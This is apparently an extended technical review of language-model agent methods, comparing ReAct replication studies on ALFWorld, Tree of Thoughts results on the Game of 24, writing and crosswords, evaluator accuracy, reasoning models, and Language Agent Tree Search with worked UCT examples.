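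Results varied by game. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, the small model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 27.5% of tasks with ReAct and only 14.7% when it made a single plan at the start. Kim and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble remembering and following the plan.

ALFWorld also suits planning ahead unusually well. Nothing in the house changes unless the agent changes it, and Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that their merged thoughts would not work in an environment that changes by itself. Chen and Chen's fixed search script shows that a routine that hardly depends on what the agent sees can solve every game. In the Wikipedia tasks, the agent often can't know what to search for next until it has read the last result. The claim that interleaving is unnecessary therefore still holds for ALFWorld. Neither version of the study tests it on question answering,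 where the case for interleaving is stronger.

### Placebo thoughts and no thoughts

GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 did slightly better with placebo thoughts, though both gains could be chance. If the agents relied on the content of their thoughts, their performance should have dropped sharply. GPT-3.5-Instruct scored 41% with placebo thoughts, which seemed close to Verma and colleagues' baseline of 44.7%, but it is almost ten points below the corrected baseline of 50.7%.

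Claude Opus dropped from 56.6% to 30%, or from 34 games to 18, which is too much to blame on a small sample. The team describes this as a decline but still concludes that task-specific reasoning is not the source of performance. For the strongest agent in their own study, it evidently was one source. (Claude did get an extra instruction to output only one action at a time, because without it every Claude model scored zero. The instruction was the same in both conditions, so it can't by itself explain the drop.)

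The paper is inconsistent about whether the exemplars with failed actions included thoughts. A diagram shows them with their ordinary thoughts in place, but the sample prompt in the appendix has none. This version raised GPT-4 to 50%, which looks like evidence that hindsight works as well as planning. If the models received the prompt in the appendix, however, the result is closer to a test of removing thoughts altogether.

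Bhambri and colleagues later ran that test directly. The newer GPT-4 solved 70% of games without thoughts and 26.7% with ReAct, while GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 34.3% without thoughts and 27.6% with ReAct. The other two models did better with thoughts. Claude Opus solved 56.6% with them and 43.3% without, and GPT-3.5-Instruct solved 50.7% with them and 44% without. All of these differences except GPT-4's are small enough to be chance.

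PaLM's results were more consistent. Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with the action-only agent on six matched pairs of prompts, and ReAct solved between 33% and 90% more games in every pair. The later study shows that this advantage does not carry over to every model, but it does not show that the PaLM result was wrong.

GPT-4's 43-point loss is so large that it may have more to do with format than with reasoning. The game accepts only exact commands, and Bhambri and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt because it wrapped its commands in explanations. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 85.1% of the same 134 games with ReAct. The extra instruction that made Claude usable cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to about 1%. GPT-4 may also have had trouble switching between thoughts and commands, but no experiment in the study tests this.

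With prompts that suited the models better, thoughts helped all four models that Kim and colleagues tested:

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | Reflection on state and goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 83.6 |

The last column is ReflAct, Kim and colleagues' own method, in which the agent writes where it is, what it is holding and how that relates to the goal, rather than what it should do next. For example, it might note that it is at cabinet 2 and has found a spray bottle, which brings it closer to placing the bottle on the toilet. Using this reflection in place of a ReAct thought doubled the score of Llama-3.1-8B. Stating just the current location or the goal did not beat ReAct, so the gain seems to come from relating the two. Kim and colleagues had an interest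 in their method winning, but the gap for the small Llama model is hard to reconcile with the claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters.

They also found games that only the ReAct agent lost, even with GPT-4o. A thought makes the model commit to fewer possible actions, which helps if the thought is right and hurts if it is wrong. This could explain why the same kind of thought raises one model's score and lowers another's. (*Computation, Not Memory*, a 2026 study of newer agents, finds that swapping in reasoning written for a different situation changes which action follows, as *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports for an agent that moves files.)

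Thoughts may matter more in games that the model has to work out as it plays. *Reason to Play* (2026) tested eight reasoning models on such games, with and without their earlier reasoning in the context. They solved 11% to 65% of the games with it and 13% to 31% without it. The paper describes a uniform collapse when the reasoning is removed, but the ranges imply that at least one weak model did no better with it.

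### Invalid actions after a thought

A useful thought should lead to a sensible next action. Verma and colleagues measured how often the game rejected the first action after a thought. The rate was 40% for GPT-3.5-Instruct, 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 90% for Claude Haiku, a smaller, weaker Claude model. They take this as evidence that the models cannot act on their thoughts.

The figure for Claude Haiku is weak evidence about its thoughts, because the model never managed to use the game's syntax correctly and the team left it out of the main results. There are no figures for GPT-4 or Claude Opus. More importantly, there is no comparison with actions that do not follow a thought. GPT-3.5-Turbo's thoughts are not the problem if it also gets 80% of those actions wrong.

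GPT-3.5-Instruct solved about half its games, but 40% of its actions were rejected, so a plausible thought did not guarantee a valid action. The rejection rate seems to depend on what the agent writes. Kim and colleagues found that reflections led to fewer rejected actions than ReAct thoughts, even though the reflections were slightly longer.

### Exemplars of another type

Success rates fell most when both exemplars came from another type of task. GPT-4 solved none of its 60 games, Claude Opus solved four, and no model reached 7%. Merging the thoughts at the front did not prevent the drop. With that prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 46.6% to 10.4%. Since the different types of task share up to 80% of their actions, Verma and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve and adapt solutions from the prompt instead of reasoning.

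But the other 20% can include the command that a task depends on. The ReAct prompt doesn't list the permitted commands, so the exemplars also serve as the instructions for the game. In this test, an agent that had to heat an egg saw only examples of moving objects, so it had to guess the wording of "heat egg 1 with microwave 1". An agent that had to clean something saw examples of cooling. In five of the six pairings, the test task requires a command that the exemplar task does not call for, so a person with the same instructions might also struggle.

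Two smaller experiments avoid this problem. When GPT-3.5-Instruct had to place two objects but the exemplars showed how to place one, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. When it had to place one object but the exemplars showed how to heat an object first, its success rate fell from 18% to zero. The exemplars contained all the commands the agent needed, so these results are the best evidence that the model was copying a routine that it couldn't adapt. The experiments cover one model and few games, since the standard set has 17 two-object games and 24 of the simplest kind.

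Other results in the same study count against a strong version of the claim. Bhambri and colleagues write that prompt designers have to supply "instance-specific" examples, but the original exemplars already use different objects and places from those in the test games. Changing the goal location and adding pointless steps never lowered a score by more than about ten points, and those drops could be due to chance. A prompt with one exemplar of each task type, which doesn't have to be matched to the task, worked about as well as two matching exemplars in the three models that could fit it. When only one of the two exemplars came from another task type, GPT-3.5-Instruct's score fell sharply, but those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude Opus did not.

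The synonym test is weaker than it looks because the replacement seems to have corrupted the exemplars. Verma and colleagues changed 36 names in the exemplars, such as "fridge" to "refrigerator", but kept the original names in the test games. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 1.6% and GPT-4 to 13.3%. The sample prompt shows that the replacement also changed letters inside other words. "Potato" became "saucepanato", and "open" became "oballpointpen", apparently because it contains "pen". The exemplar therefore included "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", which is not a command in the game. Some of the drop may have come from models copying these errors. GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude Opus lost only a few points despite the corrupted exemplars.

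Matching exemplars do not guarantee success either. Dutta and Hsiao (2024), in *Towards Autonomous Agents*, gave the original ReAct prompts to eight small open models. Google's gemma-2-9b-it solved 62% of its games and Meta's Llama-2-7b solved 8%, although both had exemplars of the right type. The models did not all attempt the same number of games because each played for 12 hours, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The weaker agents repeatedly tried to take objects from places that did not contain them, or picked up a hand towel when the task called for a cloth.

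In the 2025 version, Bhambri and colleagues try to extend the argument to WebShop, where all the models scored between about 1% and 9% with every prompt, compared with PaLM's original 40%. They suggest the scores were low because their randomly chosen shopping requests were less similar to the exemplar, but the original experiment also used one exemplar for 500 varied requests. Scores this low are little help in judging which prompt is better (GPT-4's 4% with ReAct is two purchases out of 50), so the evidence still comes almost entirely from one game.

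For the models of 2023 and early 2024, it still holds that a ReAct agent needed an example of the type of task it faced. This narrows Yao and colleagues' claim that ReAct is robust to the choice of prompt and generalises from a few examples. They matched their examples to the task type because they were following the task-specific set-up of the earlier ALFWorld work, so their six prompts could not reveal this weakness.

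### Newer models and exemplars

Stronger models depend much less on matching exemplars, but many still need some way to learn the rules of the game. Kim and colleagues print one ALFWorld exemplar for ReAct, in which the task is to put a spray bottle on a toilet, and say the printed examples are the complete set. If they used this exemplar throughout, GPT-4o solved 85.1% of all games even though the exemplar matched the type of only 18% of them. GPT-4o did far better than GPT-4 and Claude Opus, whose performance collapsed, although a list of permitted commands elsewhere in the prompt could account for part of the difference.

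Exemplars also seem to serve a different purpose for strong models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) finds that, on reasoning questions, worked examples rarely beat a plain request and mainly show the model what format to use. Format matters more in an unfamiliar game, because even a good plan fails if its commands use the wrong syntax.

Some newer agents still fail much as agents with mismatched prompts do. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, Google's Gemma-4-26B with ReAct solved 95.8% of the simplest games, which only require moving an object. It solved none of the games that involved cleaning, heating, cooling or a lamp, even with five attempts. The paper's own method brought the same model to 74.2% on cleaning and 95.2% on cooling, so the model could do these tasks. A prompt that never showed the necessary commands would produce this pattern, but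 so would other faults in the set-up. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B solved a few games of every type under ReAct.

*ReflexGrad* (2025) tested the role of exemplars more directly by removing them. Without any, GPT-5 solved 46.3% of the 134 games, below PaLM's average of 57% with matching exemplars, and the much smaller Qwen-3-8B solved 35.1%. When the agent could also revise its approach after failures within a game, the scores rose to 88.1% and 75.4%, still without exemplars. A model can therefore learn from feedback much of what a worked example would have taught it.

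## Tree of Thoughts on puzzles and writing

Unlike ReAct, Tree of Thoughts takes no outside actions and searches only among the model's own ideas. The model never searches the web, clicks or runs a command, so it gets no outside feedback on whether a line of reasoning is going well. Later methods build trees from real actions.

Six of the seven people who developed Tree of Thoughts had also worked on ReAct. In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on an arithmetic puzzle, a writing exercise and small crosswords. They chose these tasks because GPT-4 did badly on them and because they seemed to require planning or search, so the results show how much tree search can help where there is the most room for improvement.

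### Four design choices

A state is the problem plus the thoughts so far, written as s = [x, z_1, …, z_i]. To apply the method to a new task, a designer has to decide what counts as one thought, how to generate candidate thoughts, how to evaluate states and how to search.

The size of a thought depends on the task. It is a word or two in a crossword, one equation in the arithmetic puzzle and a short plan in the writing exercise. A thought should be small enough for the model to produce several good, varied versions, but large enough for it to judge whether each helps. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too long to write coherently.

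The model can generate candidate thoughts by sampling or proposing. Sampling means running the same prompt several times independently, which works well for paragraphs because two samples are rarely alike. When a thought is only a word or an equation, independent samples would often repeat each other. The designer can then ask for a list of proposals in a single response, where each proposal can depend on the earlier ones.

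The model can evaluate states by scoring each one separately or by voting among them. A score can be a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The model reasons briefly before giving a score. For example, it might work out that 5, 5 and 14 add up to 24, or that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24. Voting suits qualities that are hard to score in isolation, such as the coherence of a passage. The model compares the candidates and picks the most promising, and the program can repeat the vote and count the results.

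Older search programs used either hand-written evaluation rules, as in the chess computer Deep Blue, or evaluators trained for one game, as in AlphaGo. Tree of Thoughts instead uses the language model itself as the evaluator. Yao and colleagues argue that the model's evaluations only have to be approximately helpful.

### The two search procedures

The team used breadth-first search for the arithmetic puzzle and the writing task, which need at most three steps. With a breadth of b, it works like this:

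1. Start with the problem as the only state.
2. Generate several next thoughts for every state still in play.
3. Evaluate all the resulting states.
4. Keep the best b and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then write the answer from the best state left.

This version of breadth-first search never backtracks. Once the program discards a state, it cannot return to it, so the only protection against a bad judgement is to keep several states at once. (Computer scientists usually call this beam search.)

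Crosswords need five to ten steps, and for these the team used depth-first search:

1. Generate next thoughts for the current state and sort them by promise.
2. Evaluate the state that the best one leads to.
3. If its score is above a threshold, move there and start again from step 1. Otherwise prune it and try the next candidate.
4. After reaching a full answer or running out of candidates, return to the previous state and continue with its remaining candidates.
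5. Stop when the budget of steps runs out.

### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. Yao and colleagues took their puzzles from a website that ranks 1,362 of them by how long people take to solve them. They tested on the puzzles ranked 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard.

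An ordinary program can solve any of these puzzles by trying every path, so they are useful only as a test of whether a language model can search. There are six ways to choose the first pair of numbers, then three, then one, with four possible operations each time. That makes 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths, the count given in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025).

Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each thought is an equation that replaces two numbers with one, so a solution takes three thoughts. The model might propose these first steps, among others:

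| First equation | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | No |
| 10 × 13 = 130 | 4, 9, 130 | No |

The model is not given the last column. It labels each state "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" three times to reduce noise, and the program keeps the five best states. If 4, 4 and 10 survive, the model proposes second steps from there. Adding the fours leaves 8 and 10, which cannot make 24. Subtracting 4 from 10 leaves 4 and 6. The model should label this state "sure", because looking one step ahead gives 4 × 6 = 24. That third equation completes the solution, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

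About 60% of GPT-4's chains of thought failed at the first equation. A chain that starts with 4 + 9, for example, can no longer solve the puzzle, however well the model reasons afterwards.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Self-consistency (100 chains) | 9.0% |
| Direct answer, refined up to 10 times | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
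| Tree of Thoughts, breadth 1 | 45% |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth 5 | 74% |

Even with a breadth of one, where the model considered several equations at each step and kept only the one it judged best, the tree did about eleven times as well as a single chain of thought. Keeping five states instead of one added another 29 percentage points, probably because a good state rated only "maybe" could still be kept if it ranked in the top five.

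The refinement method received oracle feedback on whether each equation was correct, and best of 100 needs something to recognise the right answer. That would make best of 100 an unrealistic comparison for most tasks, but in this game a calculator can check the answers. A user could therefore achieve the 49% that best of 100 scored, which makes it the fairest score to compare with the tree's 74%.

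The 49% is also surprisingly low. If every chain had a 4% chance on every puzzle, 100 independent chains would solve 98% of them. GPT-4 failed all 100 times on about half the puzzles. More samples would probably have helped only slowly, because the model kept generating poor openings. The tree solves more puzzles because it makes the model explore openings that it would rarely generate otherwise.

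Tree of Thoughts also outperformed chain of thought on the later models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. *MDToC* (2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 9% of puzzles with chain of thought and 88% with Tree of Thoughts, while GPT-4o-mini went from 3% to 56%. The exact scores are less reliable than the overall advantage. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 with Tree of Thoughts solved only 41% of a random sample of 100 puzzles, even though that sample should have been easier than the original set.

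### The cost of a solved puzzle

Yao and colleagues report the average cost per puzzle. Dividing it by the success rate gives the cost per solved puzzle:

| Method | Cost per puzzle | Solved | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 direct answers | $0.13 | 33% | $0.39 |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | $0.47 | 49% | $0.96 |
| Tree of Thoughts | $0.74 | 74% | $1.00 |

The tree costs slightly more per solution than sampling 100 chains and two and a half times as much as sampling 100 direct answers, but it solves more puzzles. On 100 puzzles, switching from chains to the tree would cost another $27 and solve another 25, or about $1.08 for each additional solution. All three methods could be cheaper if they stopped at the first correct answer, and sampling might save the most, since a program can check each attempt as it arrives.

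The tree used about twice as many tokens per puzzle as 100 chains because it needed many more prompt tokens. It generated 5,500 tokens, compared with 6,700 for the chains. The paper lists only 1,400 prompt tokens for the tree, but that figure seems to be missing a digit. The other rows fit prices of $0.06 per thousand generated tokens and $0.03 per thousand prompt tokens, and at those prices the tree's total of $0.74 implies nearly 14,000 prompt tokens. Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari's *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports a total of 19,200 tokens for Tree of Thoughts, which matches the corrected sum, so the published dollar figures are probably right.

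### Creative writing

For the writing task, GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write a coherent four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending in one of them. The model wrote five plans and voted five times for the best. It then wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again. The method amounts to picking the best of five twice, since it kept only one candidate after each vote and never went back to a rejected plan.

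GPT-4 scored the passages for coherence from 1 to 10. Over 100 inputs, the averages were 6.19 for direct writing, 6.93 for writing a plan first (the chain-of-thought version) and 7.56 for the tree. GPT-4 had also chosen the tree's passages, and using the same model to choose and grade could inflate the tree's score, so the human comparison is better evidence. Some members of the team read pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 cases and the chain of thought's in 21, and found the other 38 pairs about equally coherent.

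A preference of 41 to 21 is unlikely to be chance, but the tree's passage was not clearly better in 59 of the 100 cases, and it cost more than four times as much ($0.32 against $0.07). A simpler method produced a similar gain. When GPT-4 wrote one passage directly and revised it up to five times, the average score rose from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the tree's score. Revising the tree's passages raised their average to 7.91. For writing, revising a draft seems to work at least as well as choosing among several, although no human readers compared the revised versions.

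### Crosswords and wrong "impossible" verdicts

The crosswords are five-by-five letter grids with five clues across and five down. The team tested 20 of them. This was the only one of the three tasks in which the model backtracked.

At each state, the program works out which letters the filled words fix in the remaining answers. GPT-4 proposes words along with its confidence in each, and the program tries the most promising first. The search can change a word already in the grid only by backtracking. The evaluator then considers every remaining clue, and if it judges any of them impossible to fill, the program prunes the state. In one example, the model has put "tasks" in the first row and "motor" in the second. The first column must now start with "tm", and its clue is "To heap". No suitable word starts that way, so the program should prune that state.

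The search stops after 100 steps and submits the deepest state it has reached. Yao and colleagues also tested versions without pruning, without backtracking, and with an oracle that picked out the best state the search had visited:

| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 78% | 60% | 20% |
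| Tree, oracle picks the best state | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| Tree without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

Tree of Thoughts got 60% of the words right and solved four of the 20 puzzles. Without backtracking, word accuracy fell to 20%, only slightly better than chain-of-thought prompting. The version without backtracking also had at most 20 steps instead of 100 and could overwrite words, so the lack of backtracking may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop is large, and it makes sense in a task where one wrong word blocks up to five others.

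The evaluator sometimes declared a word impossible even when the grid was complete and correct. For example, GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". The generator and the evaluator are the same model, so they share gaps in vocabulary. Asking the model three or five times will not fix such an error if it gives the same wrong answer each time.

Pruning a good state loses every solution beneath it, which is a worse error than keeping a hopeless state and wasting some steps. Without pruning, the search found the correct solution to four of the 20 puzzles, though it submitted only one of those solutions. The version with pruning could not solve three of these four within 100 steps. It found solutions to seven puzzles, so the two versions together found solutions to ten.

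Pruning still raised word accuracy overall, from 41.5% to 60%, because a search limited to 100 steps runs out of them if it explores every hopeless branch. An evaluator can therefore raise the average score while making some puzzles unsolvable, and a user who sees only the final grid cannot tell whether that has happened.

### Weaker models and easier tasks

GPT-3.5, the weaker model behind the original ChatGPT, solved 19% of the Game of 24 puzzles with the tree, against 3% with chain of thought. Yao and colleagues then split the two roles between the models:

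| Generator | Evaluator | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

Replacing the generator lowered the score by 43 percentage points, compared with only ten for the evaluator. The main difficulty in this game is therefore proposing good equations, and using a cheaper evaluator might be a sensible way to save money. The evaluator's smaller effect probably has much to do with the game. When two or three numbers are left, a few trial sums often show whether a state is any good, and the search keeps five states in case the evaluator ranks them badly.

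Tree of Thoughts added little on tasks that GPT-4 could already do. On 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose from 86% to 90%. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that depend on general knowledge, it rose from 82% to 83%. Either difference could be due to chance. Yao and colleagues also say that the main obstacle on StrategyQA is missing knowledge, which better reasoning cannot supply. They recommend Tree of Thoughts only for problems on which chain of thought does poorly.

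### How accurate the evaluator has to be

GPT-4's judgement looks much worse in other experiments on the same puzzles. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 answer a Game of 24 puzzle, check its own answer and try again if it found a fault. Accuracy fell from 5% to 3%. When they replaced GPT-4's check with a program that did the arithmetic, accuracy rose to 36%. They then dropped the feedback and asked the same question up to 25 times, stopping when the program accepted an answer, and GPT-4 solved 42% of the puzzles.

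As a checker, GPT-4 was right 87% of the time. It rejected 20.7% of the correct answers and accepted 10.4% of the wrong ones. When only one answer in 20 is correct, a checker with these error rates would accept about 4 correct answers and 10 wrong ones out of every 100 it checked, so fewer than a third of the accepted answers would be right.

Tree of Thoughts can succeed with a similar evaluator because the evaluator's task is easier. It only has to rank a few partial solutions well enough to keep a good one in the top five, and does not have to accept or reject one final answer on its own.

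Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate a tree search needs its evaluator to be. Their main task was turning questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They compared tree search with re-ranking, in which the model writes several complete programs and an evaluator picks one. To simulate evaluators of different quality, they computed scores from the true answers and randomly inverted them a fixed share of the time.

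When the evaluator's accuracy was 80% or less, tree search did consistently worse than re-ranking. At 90%, it began to do better. This seems to be because tree search relies on the evaluator throughout. If a wrong partial program gets a high score, the search keeps extending it and explores few alternatives, while re-ranking can still choose from all its complete programs.

The real evaluators mostly fell short of that threshold. When Chen and colleagues showed them one correct and one incorrect SQL program, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the correct one about 76% of the time, and the others ranged from 45% to 70%. Evaluators did much better when they also saw the results of running the programs. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved from 67% to 90% on Spider, one of the two SQL datasets.

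Even with this help, tree search did no better than re-ranking. Its best score on Spider was 67.5%, compared with 70.3% for re-ranking. With a perfect evaluator, tree search would have scored 76.2% on Spider and re-ranking 71.0%. On Bird, the harder dataset, tree search took about 266 seconds per question, while re-ranking with the same evaluator took 16. The model that wrote the programs, CodeLlama-13B, was small even for its time, and the 90% threshold may not hold for other tasks or other kinds of tree search. The need for an accurate evaluator probably does apply more widely, because any search that prunes relies on its evaluator to decide what to discard.

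Azarmehr and colleagues make the same point mathematically. They treat generation as a random walk through states and let the algorithm return to any earlier state. Suppose a solution takes n steps, and each new step is right half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. A single chain succeeds with probability 1/2^n, which is about one in a thousand for ten steps. An algorithm that recognises a dead end and retries that step needs 2n attempts on average, or 20 for ten steps.

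They prove that when the evaluator knows exactly how far each state is from the goal, the best algorithm barely needs a tree. It holds on to the best state so far, generates a next step, and moves there if the new state is better or tries again if it is not. Going back further than that never helps. In practice, a version of this algorithm with approximate scores solved 81% of Game of 24 puzzles with 15,300 tokens, against 74% and 19,200 for Tree of Thoughts. (The 81% is the better of two runs, so the true gain may be smaller.)

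Their findings on imperfect evaluators help explain the crossword results. If the errors are random and independent, the algorithm can average them out by querying the evaluator several times, with moderate extra computation. But even small errors can make an efficient search impossible if they can fall anywhere, including in the worst possible places. GPT-4's rejection of "agend" is closer to this second kind of error.

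Another approach gives the model more control over the search. In *LLM-First Search*, Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu (2025) let the model decide at each step whether to continue or return to another branch, and kept the unused branches in a queue. They report that this did better than breadth-first Tree of Thoughts on the harder versions of Sudoku and Countdown, a relative of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. They left depth-first search out of the comparison because it had done too poorly in early trials.

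### Reasoning models without a tree

Reasoning models learn in training to write long chains of thought in which they try an approach, drop it and try another. Much of what Tree of Thoughts does with an external program can therefore happen within a single response.

The first such models were far better at the Game of 24 than GPT-4 with a single chain, but they were still unreliable. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 solved 73% of an easier set and 27% of a harder one. Its arithmetic was correct, but it often gave up and wrongly concluded that no solution existed, an error similar to the crossword evaluator's false "impossible" judgments. Some other reasoning models kept going until they crashed or gave up.

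In *A Fragile Number Sense* (June 2025), Rahman and Mishra tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, on two sets of 25 puzzles, one easier and one harder. They told the models not to use code. They report that these models also struggled to search efficiently. The models received each set in a single prompt, which probably made the task harder than solving one puzzle at a time.

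By 2026 a fairly small reasoning model could solve nearly all of them. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an open model, solved 96.1% when it checked each of its finished answers and was allowed up to four attempts. This took only 16% more tokens, including the checks, than a single chain of thought, so the first attempt must usually have passed.

Bhat and colleagues got a slightly better result, 97.2%, without any branching. Their program reads the model's reasoning as it appears, checks the intermediate steps with ordinary code and interrupts when it finds an error. This method used 38% fewer tokens than letting the model reason without interruption, apparently because the model spent less time on lines of reasoning that could not work. Across their puzzle, logic and coding tests, Tree of Thoughts used 7 to 18 times as many tokens as a single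 chain.

Other methods also solve nearly all Game of 24 puzzles. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 99.2% using a trained component that chooses which approaches to try, and it needed an average of 1.13 approaches per puzzle. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 100% for a method that works forwards from the four numbers and backwards from 24, then uses a program to match the two halves. Researchers can therefore no longer use the Game of 24 to tell which method is best, and have moved to larger versions, such as the six-number puzzles in *ChainSearch* (2026), where the bound on the number of possible states is over 5,400 times as large.

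Crosswords remained harder for the reasoning models of early 2025. On seven-by-seven grids, *CrossWordBench* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 filled in 64.6% of the words correctly, o3-mini 58.7%, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, 41.0%. These figures cannot be compared with the 60% for Tree of Thoughts because the clues and grids differ from those used in 2023. The clearest difference between the models was in how well their answers fitted together. Crossing words agreed on their shared letter 89% of the time for o3-mini and 29% of the time for GPT-4o. The reasoning model was much better at keeping track of constraints, which an external program did in Tree of Thoughts.

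There is some direct evidence that search inside a response helps. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the search trees in models' written reasoning as they play a game against one another. Models that searched more won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also won more often when it searched more, in a comparison where the experimenters changed only its reasoning effort.

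*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that the model's long chains of reasoning can still get stuck on a wrong path, and suggests supplementing them with voting or tree search. On a mathematics test, taking the most common answer from many attempts raised the model's accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%.

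## ReAct and tree search on the same tasks

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) combines the search used in Tree of Thoughts with the actions used in ReAct. It builds a tree out of ReAct-style steps, so each branch contains real actions and the observations that followed them. Zhou, Yan and colleagues first released the method in October 2023 and describe it in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (2024). They tested it against ReAct and Tree of Thoughts on the same questions and programming problems, and against ReAct in the WebShop store.

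LATS beat ReAct on every task. On the questions, however, each method received feedback on whether its answers were correct, which is rarely available when an agent works for a user. Other researchers later found that plain retries solved slightly more of the programming problems than LATS, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

### Six operations

Tree of Thoughts scores a state when creating it and then relies on that score. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known from Go-playing programs, makes many attempts and uses each result to decide where to look next. LATS is a version of MCTS in which a language model proposes and judges the moves.

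Each node in the tree holds the task plus all the actions and observations so far. LATS repeats these operations:

1. Selection: starting from the root, the program follows the most promising child at each level until it reaches a node with no children.
2. Expansion: the model samples several actions from that node, usually five. The program executes each one, and each action with its observation becomes a new child.
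3. Evaluation: the model scores each new child.
4. Simulation: the program keeps extending the best-scoring child in the same way until the attempt ends, for example with an answer or a purchase. If the attempt succeeds, the search stops.
5. Backpropagation: if the attempt falls short, the program uses its result to update the value of every node along the path.
6. Reflection: the model writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try instead, and the program adds it to the prompt for later attempts.

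The cycle repeats until an attempt succeeds or the budget of attempts runs out. Zhou and colleagues allowed 50 attempts on HotpotQA and 30 in the shop, both within the range of 20 to 50 that the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) suggests for agents.

The reflection step comes from Reflexion, an earlier method in which an agent makes a full attempt, criticises it and starts again. In one of the exemplars for the shop, the agent has spent $100 on a variety pack of chips when the customer's limit was $30. In its reflection, the agent notes the mistake and plans to use a simpler search, then check the price and ingredients.

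Game-playing programs normally simulate by playing out imaginary moves. Reasoning via Planning (RAP), an earlier use of MCTS with language models, similarly has the model predict what each action would lead to. LATS executes its actions instead, so it doesn't depend on the model's predictions, but it has to be able to return to an earlier state. This is easy when the agent is only reading Wikipedia, since the program can restore the earlier text and continue from there, but much harder on a live website.

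### How LATS chooses a branch

The initial value of a node combines two scores:

V(s) = λ·LM(s) + (1 − λ)·SC(s)

LM(s) is the model's own judgement, a correctness score from 1 to 10 that the prompt asks it to give after analysing the trajectory so far. The model gives this score after seeing the observation that the action produced, whereas the evaluator in Tree of Thoughts has only the model's own reasoning. SC(s) is a self-consistency score, which favours actions that the model sampled more often from the same state. The weight λ was 0.5 for HotpotQA and 0.8 for shopping and programming.

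There is little evidence that the self-consistency score helps. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 50 Game of 24 puzzles, and removing it lowered the success rate from 44% to 40%, a difference of two puzzles.

If the program always followed the node with the highest value, it could get stuck on a branch that only looked good. It therefore adds a bonus for nodes that it has rarely visited:

UCT(s) = V(s) + w·√(ln N(p) / N(s))

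UCT stands for "upper confidence bound applied to trees". N(s) is the number of visits to the node, N(p) is the number of visits to its parent, and w sets how much the search explores.

Suppose w is 1 and the search has visited the parent 10 times. Child A has a value of 0.4 and 3 visits, and child B has a value of 0.6 and 6 visits.

- UCT(A) = 0.4 + √(2.30/3) = 1.28
- UCT(B) = 0.6 + √(2.30/6) = 1.22

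The program selects A, although its value is lower, because it has explored A less. With w at 0.5, the totals would be 0.84 for A and 0.91 for B, and it would select B. On HotpotQA, lowering w from 1 to 0.5 reduced LATS's score from 63% to 55%, while raising it to 2 made no difference.

If the attempt through A fails and earns a reward of 0, backpropagation averages the 0 into A's value, which falls to (0.4 × 3 + 0)/4 = 0.3. A now has 4 visits and its parent has 11, so A's total is 1.07. B's total is higher, at 1.23, so the program goes to B next.

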